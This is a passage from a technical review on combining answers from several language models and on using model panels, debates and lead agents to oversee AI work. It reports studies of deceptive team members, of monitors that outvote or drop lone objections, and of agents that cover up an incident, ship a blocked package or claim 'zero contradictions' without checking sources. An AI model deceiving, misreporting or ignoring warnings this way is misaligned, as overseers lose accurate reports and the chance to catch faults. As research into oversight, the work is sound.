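Li and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiment had used a weaker single model, which Wang and colleagues had not named. The 2024 paper also reports a score for each model as a proposer (a model that supplies answers to the aggregator), apparently working alone. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat scored the same 56.7%, which supports the suspicion.

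| Source of the six answers | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Six different models | 61.3% | 59.1% |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat only | 56.7% | Not tested |
| WizardLM-2-8x22B only | 63.8% | 65.7% |

If this reading is right, the 2024 data already showed one well-chosen model beating the mixed team, and the two papers disagree mostly because they compared the team with different models.

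Diversity still has some value. Li and colleagues tested about 70 combinations of answers on each of three benchmarks and fitted this formula:

performance = α × average quality + β × diversity + γ

Quality and diversity both helped on all three benchmarks, but quality helped more. With the two on a common scale, the coefficient for quality (α) was 2.6, 4.5 and 4.7, and the coefficient for diversity (β) was 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. In a later test, adding answers from a model of similar ability to a pool of 30 answers from one model raised accuracy by about 2%, and adding answers from a weaker model lowered it by more than 1.5%.

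Their results also show an aggregator losing correct answers. On a test of reasoning about computer code, the best model scored 49.5% alone. None of the 13 mixed teams scored above 47.0%, although ten of them included answers from that model. The aggregator scored only 36.3% on the same test by itself, so it may have failed to pick out the correct answers it received.

### Selector quality and its threshold

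Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, offer a different explanation for the dispute. They argue that a diverse team produces some excellent answers and some poor ones, so its value depends on how well the system picks among them. They define selector quality, s, using two averages over many questions. M is the quality of a randomly chosen answer, and O is the quality of the best answer to each question. Then:

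s = (average quality of the chosen answers − M) / (O − M)

Random choice gives s = 0 and perfect choice gives s = 1. Rearranging the definition, the chosen answers have an average quality of M + s(O − M). If the best single model has an average quality of B, the team beats it when:

M + s(O − M) > B, or s > (B − M) / (O − M)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold. In an invented example, three models answer equal numbers of questions in three subjects, and each answer gets a score out of 10.

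| Model | Programming | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Y | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Z | 4 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Best available answer | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Here M is 6, O is 9 and B is 7, so the threshold is (7 − 6) / (9 − 6), or 1/3. A selector with s = 2/3 gets an average of 8 from the team, which beats model X. One with s = 1/6 gets 6.5, so it would be better to use X alone.

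Model Z is the worst on average but gives the best medical answers. Removing it would lower the average from 8 to 7.5 if s stayed at 2/3, but raise it from 6 to 6.5 if the system chose at random. A contributor who is usually wrong is therefore worth keeping only if the aggregator can tell when they are right.

The threshold depends on the assumption that repeated answers from one model are equally good, so a selector gains nothing by choosing among them. If the answers vary in quality and the best of three from X averages 8, a team of three copies of X scores 7 + s. The diverse team then wins only if 6 + 3s > 7 + s, which raises the threshold to 1/2. There is evidence that answers do vary. When Li and colleagues had each of two models blend four of its own answers, the models' win rates rose by 1.8 and 2.6 points.

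Maryanskyy and colleagues assign blending a selector quality of about zero or less, which means a blended answer should be no better than the team's average. Earlier results contradict this. Li and colleagues got a win rate of 59.1% by blending answers from the original team of six models, whose individual win rates ranged from 25% to 53% and averaged 37%. Both sides also used the same aggregator in their two-layer tests, so a difference in how well the aggregator chose can't easily explain why they disagreed.

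### Choosing and blending on 42 tasks

Maryanskyy and colleagues then compared selection and synthesis directly on 42 tasks, six in each of seven categories such as coding, ethics and summarization. Their main team was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one condition, a panel of three other models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3) chose the best of the team's answers. In another, the team members voted for the best answer, and in a third, Claude Sonnet blended the answers into one.

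The panel compared every final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means the system did as well as Opus. The last column shows a second evaluation by judges that had not helped choose any answers.

| Team | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Judges choose | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Members vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
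| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Claude Sonnet blends | 17.9% | 31.2% |
| Opus, Gemini, Claude Haiku | Judges choose | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Opus three times | Judges choose | 51.2% | 50.0% |

The 81.0% win rate is circular because the same judges chose the answers and scored them. Suppose all three members' answers are equally good, but the judges favor an arbitrary feature such as numbered headings. The team's Opus answer closely resembles the Opus answer it competes against, so when the judges choose it, they will score a tie, which counts as half a win. When they choose another member's answer, it will be one they rated above Opus's, and they will rate it higher again when scoring. If they choose each member's answer a third of the time, the win rate will be 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 100%, or 83%, with no difference in quality.

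Judges who disagreed with one another, as these often did, would produce a lower figure, but the example still shows that the 81.0% is weak evidence. The team of three Opus copies gave such similar answers that the judges had almost nothing to choose between. It therefore need not have scored highly even if the judges were inflating the results, although Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that it would have.

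The independent results are more credible, though they come from only two judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5, because a third rated 99.6% of its comparisons as ties. Choosing still did best, but by a much smaller margin. Its lead over blending fell from 63.1 points to 29.9, a drop of 53%, and its lead over voting fell from 31.4 points to 10.5, a drop of 67%. The paper describes win rates as shrinking by 53% to 67%, but those percentages fit the gaps between conditions, not the win rates.

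Using Opus as the baseline is also a problem because it may not have been the best member of the team. If GPT-5.4 was generally better at these tasks, a team that always chose GPT-5.4's answer would beat Opus without benefiting from diversity. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the team with its strongest member.

The comparison is also unfair to blending, because Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, wrote the blended answers. The 17.9% could reflect Sonnet's writing as much as the method. Wang and colleagues had found that, with the same six proposers, win rates ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on which model did the blending. A fairer test would have Opus write the blend, or compare Sonnet's blend with an answer Sonnet wrote alone.

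The team with Claude Haiku, a weaker model, did better than the team with GPT-5.4, and its lead of about 12 points hardly changed under independent judges. This fits the example of model Z, although the researchers had not planned the comparison. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku also changed both the strength of the team and the mix of companies behind it.

### Preferred answers and faithful ones

These win rates are weak evidence about faithfulness. Six of the 42 tasks involved summarization, including tasks on customer feedback and on a legal case with several opinions, but the scores measure only which text the judges preferred. The study did not check whether the summaries included a lone customer's complaint or the reasoning in a dissenting opinion. A summary that leaves out an objection may read better, and LLM judges are poor at noticing omissions.

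Choosing one summary also loses less here than choosing one person's opinion would, because all three models summarized the same source and the chosen summary could include every view in that source.

Questions with known answers provide better evidence about whether an aggregator can recover a correct minority answer, and they don't clearly favour blending or choosing. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) tested both on a benchmark of visual puzzles. Having judges choose an answer solved seven more puzzles than majority voting, and in all seven the correct answer was in the minority. Letting the judges also write blended solutions solved only one more puzzle, and most of the 17 solutions they wrote did not change the final choice.

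Blending did better in *Compute as Teacher* (2025), where a model combined several of its own attempts at each question. The blended answer differed from the majority answer on 5% to 7% of questions, and was right in 82% to 86% of those cases. On about 1% of questions, it was right even though every attempt was wrong, which is impossible when choosing among the attempts. Excluding those questions, the figures imply that blending recovered a correct minority answer on roughly 3% to 5% of all questions.

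Blending and choosing may differ less in practice than in principle. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier evidence that blended answers often copy one of the inputs, and reports that selection can work as well as blending. Selection is also easier to train, because researchers can check every candidate answer in advance, whereas each blended answer is new and must be checked separately.

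### Aggregators that favour their own work

In the original Mixture-of-Agents system, the final aggregator was also one of the six proposers, so it could favour its own answer. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". The evaluator gave the answer proposed by Qwen, the aggregator, a preference score of 0.35 and WizardLM's answer 0.99. Qwen's blended answer relied heavily on the wording of its original proposal but included WizardLM's point that the song had spent 12 weeks at the top of the American chart. The blended answer also scored 0.99, so the self-preference did no visible harm in this case.

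Self-preference could do more harm when an aggregator combines contributions from people and models, because the human work may be better. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, gives models tasks its staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a model's score as the share of requirements it meets from a list that would also apply to an employee's work. In October 2026 the leading models averaged 65%, which Epoch counts as a failure because it would reject or revise such work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

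An aggregator that rates answers higher for matching its own style could discard a person's correct objection in favour of a worse answer it wrote itself. An aggregator that contributed no answers can't favour its own, but it may still favour those from models made by the same company.

However, self-preference doesn't always appear. In the 42-task experiment, Claude Sonnet both wrote and judged the blended answers, and it gave them a win rate of 23.4%, between the 13.1% and 34.5% given by the other two judges.

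### One deceptive member

Mixture-of-Agents systems also assume that every contributor is honest. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested what happens when this assumption fails by making some models argue for false conclusions. Their system had three models in the first layer, three in the second and one final aggregator.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a single deceptive member in the second layer lowered the win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%. The aggregator scored 38.1% on its own, so one deceptive member in seven cancelled the benefit of using several models. More capable deceivers did more damage, with a 405-billion-parameter model lowering the win rate by 11.3 points and an 8-billion-parameter one by 7.0.

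The worst result came from QuALITY, a reading test with four options per question. The researchers split each passage among the members and gave the final aggregator none of it, so it had to rely on what the others wrote. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3% when one member was deceptive. Removing that member improved accuracy by 15 to 45 points across the set-ups tested, even though its part of the passage was lost too.

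This test exaggerates how much the honest team helps, because its members already had the correct answer and only had to argue for it. It also exaggerates how vulnerable the aggregator is, because the aggregator had no text to check their arguments against.

Larger aggregators were more robust on a version of the reading test in which every other member had the full passage.

| Size of final aggregator (Llama 3.1) | Accuracy, all honest | Accuracy, one deceptive member | Loss |
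|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 98.2% | 71.8% | 26.4 points |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 87.8% | 9.6 points |
| 405 billion | 99.0% | 91.8% | 7.2 points |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, though, a deceptive member did about the same damage whatever the aggregator's size, so a larger aggregator is not a reliable defence. One possible reason for the difference is that the reading test has a single right answer for the honest members to agree on, while their answers to an open-ended question are less likely to contradict a false claim.

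### Defences that remove the outlier

Wolf and colleagues tested four defences that don't require knowing which agents are deceptive. They took inspiration from the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated votes with random draws to limit the influence of any one family.

- Dropout & Vote has the aggregator answer once for each possible subset of the inputs, then returns the most common answer.
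- Dropout & Cluster produces the same set of answers, sorts them into two groups by their embeddings, discards the smaller group and has the aggregator combine the rest.
- Cluster & Filter sorts the inputs themselves into two groups and discards the smaller one before the aggregator reads them.
- Cluster & Prompt sorts the inputs in the same way but gives the aggregator all of them, with labels showing which group each belongs to.

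| Defence | Reading accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No deceptive member | 92% | 49.2% |
| One deceptive member, no defence | 44% | 37.9% |
| Cluster & Prompt | 55% | Not applicable |
| Dropout & Vote | 61% | Not applicable |
| Dropout & Cluster | 80% | 50.1% |
| Cluster & Filter | 82% | 50.2% |

Three inputs have seven non-empty subsets, and each input appears in four of them. The deceptive member therefore influences most of the answers that Dropout & Vote counts, which probably limits how much the vote can help.

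The two most effective defences work by discarding a minority. Cluster & Filter does this even when no model is deceptive, because dividing three different inputs into two groups always leaves one alone. The filter removes that input without checking whether it is true, so the aggregator never receives it even if it is the only correct answer. In the three-model debates studied by He and colleagues, the lone agent was right in about a quarter of two-to-one splits, so a filter like this would often remove a correct answer from a team with no deceptive models.

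Protecting every outlier also protects false claims, which can be just as unusual as correct objections. A method that measures only how far a review differs from the others would score the tenth reviewer of the backup program much the same as a saboteur who invents a fault. Cluster & Prompt, the defence that keeps outliers, was 27 points less accurate on the reading test than Cluster & Filter.

The conflict mainly affects aggregators that must decide whether a claim is right, because an aggregator that only represents its contributors can report a lone claim without endorsing it. To decide, an aggregator needs some way to test the claim, and the reading experiment provided none. Keeping outliers may therefore do less harm than the 27-point gap suggests in systems where the aggregator can consult the source or run the program.

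## Panels and debates that oversee AI

An AI system can produce far more work than the person responsible for it has time to check. One response is to have several models review the work and send that person a single verdict. The person can often settle an objection by running the program or opening the source, but only if the objection reaches them.

### Outvoted judges on a fact-checking panel

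*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested how a panel of LLM judges handles evidence that points both ways. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini judged 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset that pairs each claim with evidence collected by people. A judge could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The panel returned the majority verdict.

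One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so anyone who read only the verdict would have missed that qualification.

The dataset labels 150 of the claims as conflicting, and the panel gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of them. One judge's vote was unusable in one of these cases. Of the other 27 verdicts, 14 were unanimous, and in 13 the majority outvoted a judge who had flagged the conflict. Almost half of the failures therefore came from the way the panel counted votes. The panel's average confidence was above 0.85 in 24 of the 28 cases, so confidence scores would not have exposed most of the failures.

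Xu also tried a rule that returns "conflicting" whenever at least one judge does.

| Rule | Conflicts recognised, of 150 | One-sided claims judged correctly, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 116 | 78 |
| "Conflicting" if any judge says so | 134 | 67 |

The second rule recognises 18 more conflicts and misjudges 11 more one-sided claims. That balance looks favourable because Xu included extra conflicting claims in order to study them. In the part of AVeriTeC that supplied most of the other claims, 38 of 500 are conflicting and 427 are one-sided. At the same rates, the rule would recognise about 5 more conflicts there and wrongly report about 47 more. That would make the rule a poor choice if the panel's verdict were final, but it could be a good one if a person reviewed the claims marked "conflicting".

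The rule can't help with the 14 unanimous verdicts, because no judge dissented. But the judges may have detected conflicting evidence that their verdicts left out. Xu gave newer models the same claims and separately asked them whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims for which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. Each time, they quoted evidence for both sides. A single judge can therefore leave out an objection before its verdict reaches the aggregator.

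Asking judges to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict helped somewhat. It led GPT-5.6 Terra to give 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but also to report conflict in 11 more claims that had none.

The instructions in the main test strongly encouraged judges to report conflicts and included three worked examples. With neutral instructions, four newer judges gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of conflicting claims, compared with 21% to 48% under the original instructions. A typical panel may therefore suppress more conflicts than this one did. However, the labels are uncertain, so some of the 13 outvoted judges may have been wrong. When two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two different ones.

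### How many flags should trigger a check

The choice between these rules determines when a person gets involved. Suppose five reviewers assess each piece of an AI system's work. Each reviewer has a 0.4 chance of flagging faulty work and a 0.05 chance of flagging sound work. The reviewers err independently, and the panel escalates the work to a person once enough of them flag it.

The chance that all five miss a fault is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so escalating on a single flag catches 92% of faults. The chance that nobody flags sound work is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the same rule raises a false alarm on 23% of sound work. The last two columns of the table assume 1,000 pieces of work, of which 50 are faulty.

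| Flags needed | Faults caught | False alarms on sound work | Faults caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 23% | 46 | 215 |
| 2 | 66% | 2.3% | 33 | 21 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.1% | 16 | 1 |

Requiring three flags is majority voting, and it misses two thirds of the faults. The jury theorem does not support majority voting here, because each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right about faulty work. A flag is still evidence of a fault, since a reviewer is eight times as likely to flag faulty work as sound work.

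Escalating on one flag instead of two catches 13 more faults and adds about 193 false alarms, or about 15 for each extra fault. It is worth doing if missing a fault does more harm than 15 unnecessary checks. A typo in a manual probably doesn't meet that standard, but a program that deletes customers' files does.

Suppose that a model summarizes the five reviews and omits 30% of the flags that only one reviewer raised. Exactly one reviewer flags a fault 26% of the time, so the one-flag rule loses 0.3 × 26%, or about 8 points, and its detection rate falls from 92% to 84%. If the summarizer omitted half of the lone flags, the rate would fall to 79%. In the council experiment by Wu and colleagues, the synthesis model lost roughly half of the points that only one model had made.

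At the 30% rate, the omissions also reduce false alarms from 23% of sound work to 17%. A manager who counts only false alarms would think the summarizer had improved the panel, because no one sees the missed faults.

### Reviewers that share blind spots

Real reviewers do not err independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. In the main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

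By Yang and colleagues' variance formula, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the last four together added only 0.22 to that figure. The right answer was whatever most people chose, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Even so, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result: ten openly available judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

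A panel can still be useful when its judges' errors are correlated. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but the 21-judge panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, outperformed every individual judge. It did so even though the 21 judges were worth only 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families lowered the correlation but left the judges far from independent.

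Correlation also changes which escalation rule is best. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and half are obscure, and each reviewer flags the obvious ones 70% of the time and the obscure ones 10% of the time. The average is still 40%, but the correlation is 0.375, so the five reviewers are equivalent to two independent ones at spotting faults. Suppose also that a tenth of sound work looks suspicious, and each reviewer flags that tenth 41% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. Each reviewer's false alarm rate still averages 5%.

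| Flags needed | Faults caught: independent | Faults caught: correlated | False alarms: independent | False alarms: correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 70% | 23% | 14% |
| 2 | 66% | 53% | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 32% | 42% | 0.1% | 3.3% |

A second flag is now much weaker confirmation. Requiring one would cut false alarms to a tenth if the reviewers were independent, but here it only halves them, because whatever misled the first reviewer probably misled the second too.

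Lone flags also matter more for obscure faults. The one-flag rule catches 41% of these faults, the two-flag rule 8% and the three-flag rule 1%. Over 90% of the lone flags on faulty work concern obscure faults, so a summarizer that omits lone flags mostly hides problems that the other panelists tend to miss.

An overseer can look for signs that a panel's votes are correlated. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, suggest comparing how often the panel splits with how often equally accurate independent advisers would split. A panel that splits less often than expected has what they call a "dissent deficit". If the deficit remains after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy, it suggests that the advisers share errors and that their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The method works only if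 the system keeps the individual votes.

### Debates and meta-judges

The reviewers described so far work separately. In a debate, reviewers read and answer one another's arguments before reaching a verdict. A meta-judge instead reads several independent judgments, then selects one or writes its own.

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods at choosing the better of two AI answers. In the debate, a judge gave a verdict, a critic challenged it, and the judge could then revise it, for up to three rounds. The researchers repeated each comparison with a change that should not have affected the verdict, such as swapping the answers' order or stating that most people preferred one of them. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

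The table shows results for three models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. In the debates, each model argued against a copy of itself. The meta-judges read judgments from four models.

| Change and model | Judge alone | Debate, round 1 | Debate, round 3 | Meta-judge selects | Meta-judge writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order: GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 67% | 65% | 82% | 82% |
| Order: Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 77% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
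| Order: DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 72% | 72% | 84% | 83% |
| Majority claim: GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 67% | 70% | 74% | 78% |
| Majority claim: Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 76% | 76% | 76% | 73% |
| Majority claim: DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 72% | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Debate made the verdicts less consistent in every row. Most of the drop came in the first round, and further rounds did not restore the lost consistency. Meta-judges scored close to a judge working alone, and they did worse when they read two judgments than when they read four.

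Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their consistency measure would also penalize a debate that reached different verdicts when repeated on identical inputs. The comparison doesn't control for this variation. The instructions encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which probably made the verdicts less stable. They also make the critic's objections weak evidence of a fault, because the critic would probably have objected even if there were none.

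The choice of critic made a large difference. When GPT-4o-mini debated a model that the researchers had modified to ignore the order of its inputs, its consistency after a change of order was 82% in the first round and 83% in the third. Adding the same modified model to the meta-judges' pool had little effect, and meta-judges that selected a judgment did not favour that model's. Meta-judges may therefore fail to identify a more reliable judgment even when it is included in their input.

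Debate can also remove dissent by creating agreement. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had six copies of a model judge pairs of answers, one by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4. At low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output less random, copies of GPT-3.5 reached a consensus within one or two rounds that favoured GPT-3.5's answers. Their agreement with human judges also fell.

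Okawa explains this with a model from physics. Let m be the average vote, counting +1 for one option and −1 for the other. Let c be the agents' tendency to conform, b their initial bias towards the first option, and T the temperature. In a simplified form, the next average vote is:

next m = tanh((c × m + b) / T)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. With c = 1, b = 0.1 and T = 0.5, about 60% of agents choose the first option before they see any other votes. The share rises to 77% after one round of discussion, 93% after two and 98% after three, although no agent has introduced new evidence. With T = 2, the share rises only from 52% to about 55%. The tipping point is T = c, above which conformity is too weak to turn a slight bias into a consensus.

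Small groups behave less predictably than the formula suggests, and models differ in how much they conform. In a test of gender bias, DeepSeek V3 conformed strongly, while GPT-4.1 models tended to move slightly away from the other agents' choices. Mixing models or temperatures weakened the consensus, and mixing temperatures also made judges more accurate. In the simplest experiments, though, agents saw only one another's choices. If they also saw arguments, they might conform less, or they might be persuaded to agree for good reasons.

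Neither study tests the best argument for debate, that a critic may find a fault every independent reviewer would miss. They do suggest collecting verdicts before discussion begins. If three of five reviewers approve the work before a debate and all five approve it afterward, a person who sees both results can ask what changed the other two reviewers' minds.

Oversight also depends on whether the person reads the debate or a summary of it. A person who reads the debate sees each objection in the debater's own words, but may still misjudge it or find a wrong argument persuasive. Someone reading a summary can make the same mistakes, and the summary may also soften an objection or leave it out. The judge in Ma and colleagues' debates read the critic's arguments directly, so those results don't show how well a judge would do with a summary. A useful experiment would be to plant faults in an AI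 system's work, give some people the full debates and others the summaries, and count how many faults each group finds.

### Lead agents that report no contradictions

In teams of AI agents, a lead agent often writes such summaries. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with its own files and tools. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The researchers found no case in which an agent reopened a document or consulted a source again to check another agent's factual claim.

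In one run, the team had to find out who won the 2026 football World Cup. The lead asked its colleagues, read the passages they quoted and, without opening any of the sources, reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The report was accurate, but "zero contradictions" meant only that nobody had told the lead of one. It would have had the same grounds for the claim if a colleague had invented the quotations.

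A lead may also report too early or ask too few of its colleagues. Leads often submitted their work before every agent they had contacted replied, especially in larger teams. In a legal task, a lead contacted none of its three colleagues, then wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, although one of those colleagues had the report. The memo still scored 0.75 out of 1 because the scoring covered its content and not how the lead had gathered it.

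Some objections reached the lead and had no effect. In one simulated security incident, a lead with secret instructions to cover up the facts isolated the wrong computer. An analyst agent objected and named the right one in the text of its final report, but entered the wrong one in the field for the isolated computer. Software that collected only the fields would have found no disagreement. In another task, a security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", and the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. A summary that preserved that warning would have helped only if someone with authority had read it before the release.

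These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. Shekkizhar and colleagues used AI to tag most of the behaviour, so they may have missed some checks. They also designed many tasks so that agents had conflicting interests, and an oversight panel whose members all work for one person might behave better. Agents did check facts when the system forced them to, for example by automatically comparing results and rejecting them until they matched. An overseer could similarly require the lead to list whom it asked, who replied and which sources it opened itself. The report of "zero contradictions" would then also have shown that the lead had opened none of the sources.

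### What to show the person responsible

Publishing the vote split is the simplest way to reveal dissent. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to a vote split. They asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one, three or five AI systems. These systems were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their predictions.

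People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but having five didn't help further. They relied too much on advice when the advisers agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Wider disagreement confused people, partly because they had too much information to process. A summary that hides a lone dissenter therefore removes a useful prompt to reconsider, but reading every argument on both sides may not improve a person's decision.

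Splits also become common as panels grow, even when nothing is wrong. If each adviser is independently right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, Sasahara and colleagues calculate the chance that a panel of K has at least two votes on each side as:

1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

Suppose a panel counts as split when at least two advisers disagree with the majority. If advisers err independently and each is right 90% of the time, a panel of five splits 8% of the time and a panel of 20 splits 61% of the time. The majority in the larger panel is right more than 99.999% of the time, so a person who investigated every split would waste a lot of effort. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is more likely to split than to have a correct majority. At 70% accuracy, this is true of panels of 14 or more.

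The margin of a panel's vote is more informative than whether the panel split. If 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, split eight to six, the odds that the eight are right are (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%. Two advisers who agree provide equally strong evidence, because only the margin matters. Publishing the margin with an estimate like this would help people avoid overreacting, although the estimate is too high for large margins when the advisers' errors are correlated.

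A vote count omits what the dissenters found and how serious it is. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that a warning of a potentially serious risk stay visible even when the system presents a single reconciled answer. Quoting the dissenter directly keeps the warning visible and prevents a summarizer from softening it.

Reading the flags raised by only one reviewer is manageable. In the example with five independent reviewers, 1,000 pieces of work produce about 206 such flags. At 100 words each, they total 20,600 words, compared with 1.5 million for all 5,000 reviews at 300 words each. Checking the flags is harder because 193 of the 206 are false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take more than 34 hours and find 13 faults.

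A person can narrow the list by severity and ease of testing. They could check a lone flag only if it alleges serious harm, and require a second flag for anything else. They could also start with claims that a quick test can settle, such as whether restoring a backup deletes newer files. But reviewers may exaggerate a fault to get attention, and a deceptive contributor certainly would. Quoting an objection verbatim also preserves whatever makes it persuasive, even if it is wrong, so quoting works best when someone can test the claim.

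Letting contributors check the summary is a safeguard against omission that takes less work. The Habermas Machine's critique round lets people object to a draft statement, but a reviewer on an oversight panel only needs to confirm that the summary states its objection correctly. Suppose reviewers notice 80% of the cases where the summarizer leaves out their lone flag. The share of lone flags lost then falls from 30% to 6%, and the one-flag rule catches 91% of faults instead of 84%. False alarms rise from 17% to 21% of sound work, because reviewers also restore mistaken objections.

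LLM judges are generally poor at noticing omissions, but a reviewer checking a summary for one point it has already made has an easier task. It should not see the other reviewers' votes first, since Okawa's results suggest that it might then drop its objection. It should answer only whether the summary is accurate, because asking whether it agrees would encourage it to change its verdict.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) consider how a country might write the document of values used to train its own AI model. They propose marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would contain a main text and one or more minority texts with equal standing. They think the same group should draft all of them, because minority texts drafted separately would be worse, and poor drafting can weaken a position without anyone noticing.

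The same reasoning applies to a summary that gives the majority's case a polished paragraph and the objection a vague sentence. However, the simulations by Beltoft and colleagues tested whether the process could withstand participants acting in bad faith, not whether joint drafting produces equally good texts. A majority that drafts its opponents' case might also weaken it unintentionally, so the dissenters should at least check the result.

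Beltoft and colleagues would limit minority texts so that readers don't face one on every point. They would allow one only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, is shared by a group rather than held by individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. Those limits make sense for a statement of values, but on an oversight panel they would exclude the most important objections. For example, they would exclude the objection of the tenth reviewer of the backup program, who is one individual making a factual claim.
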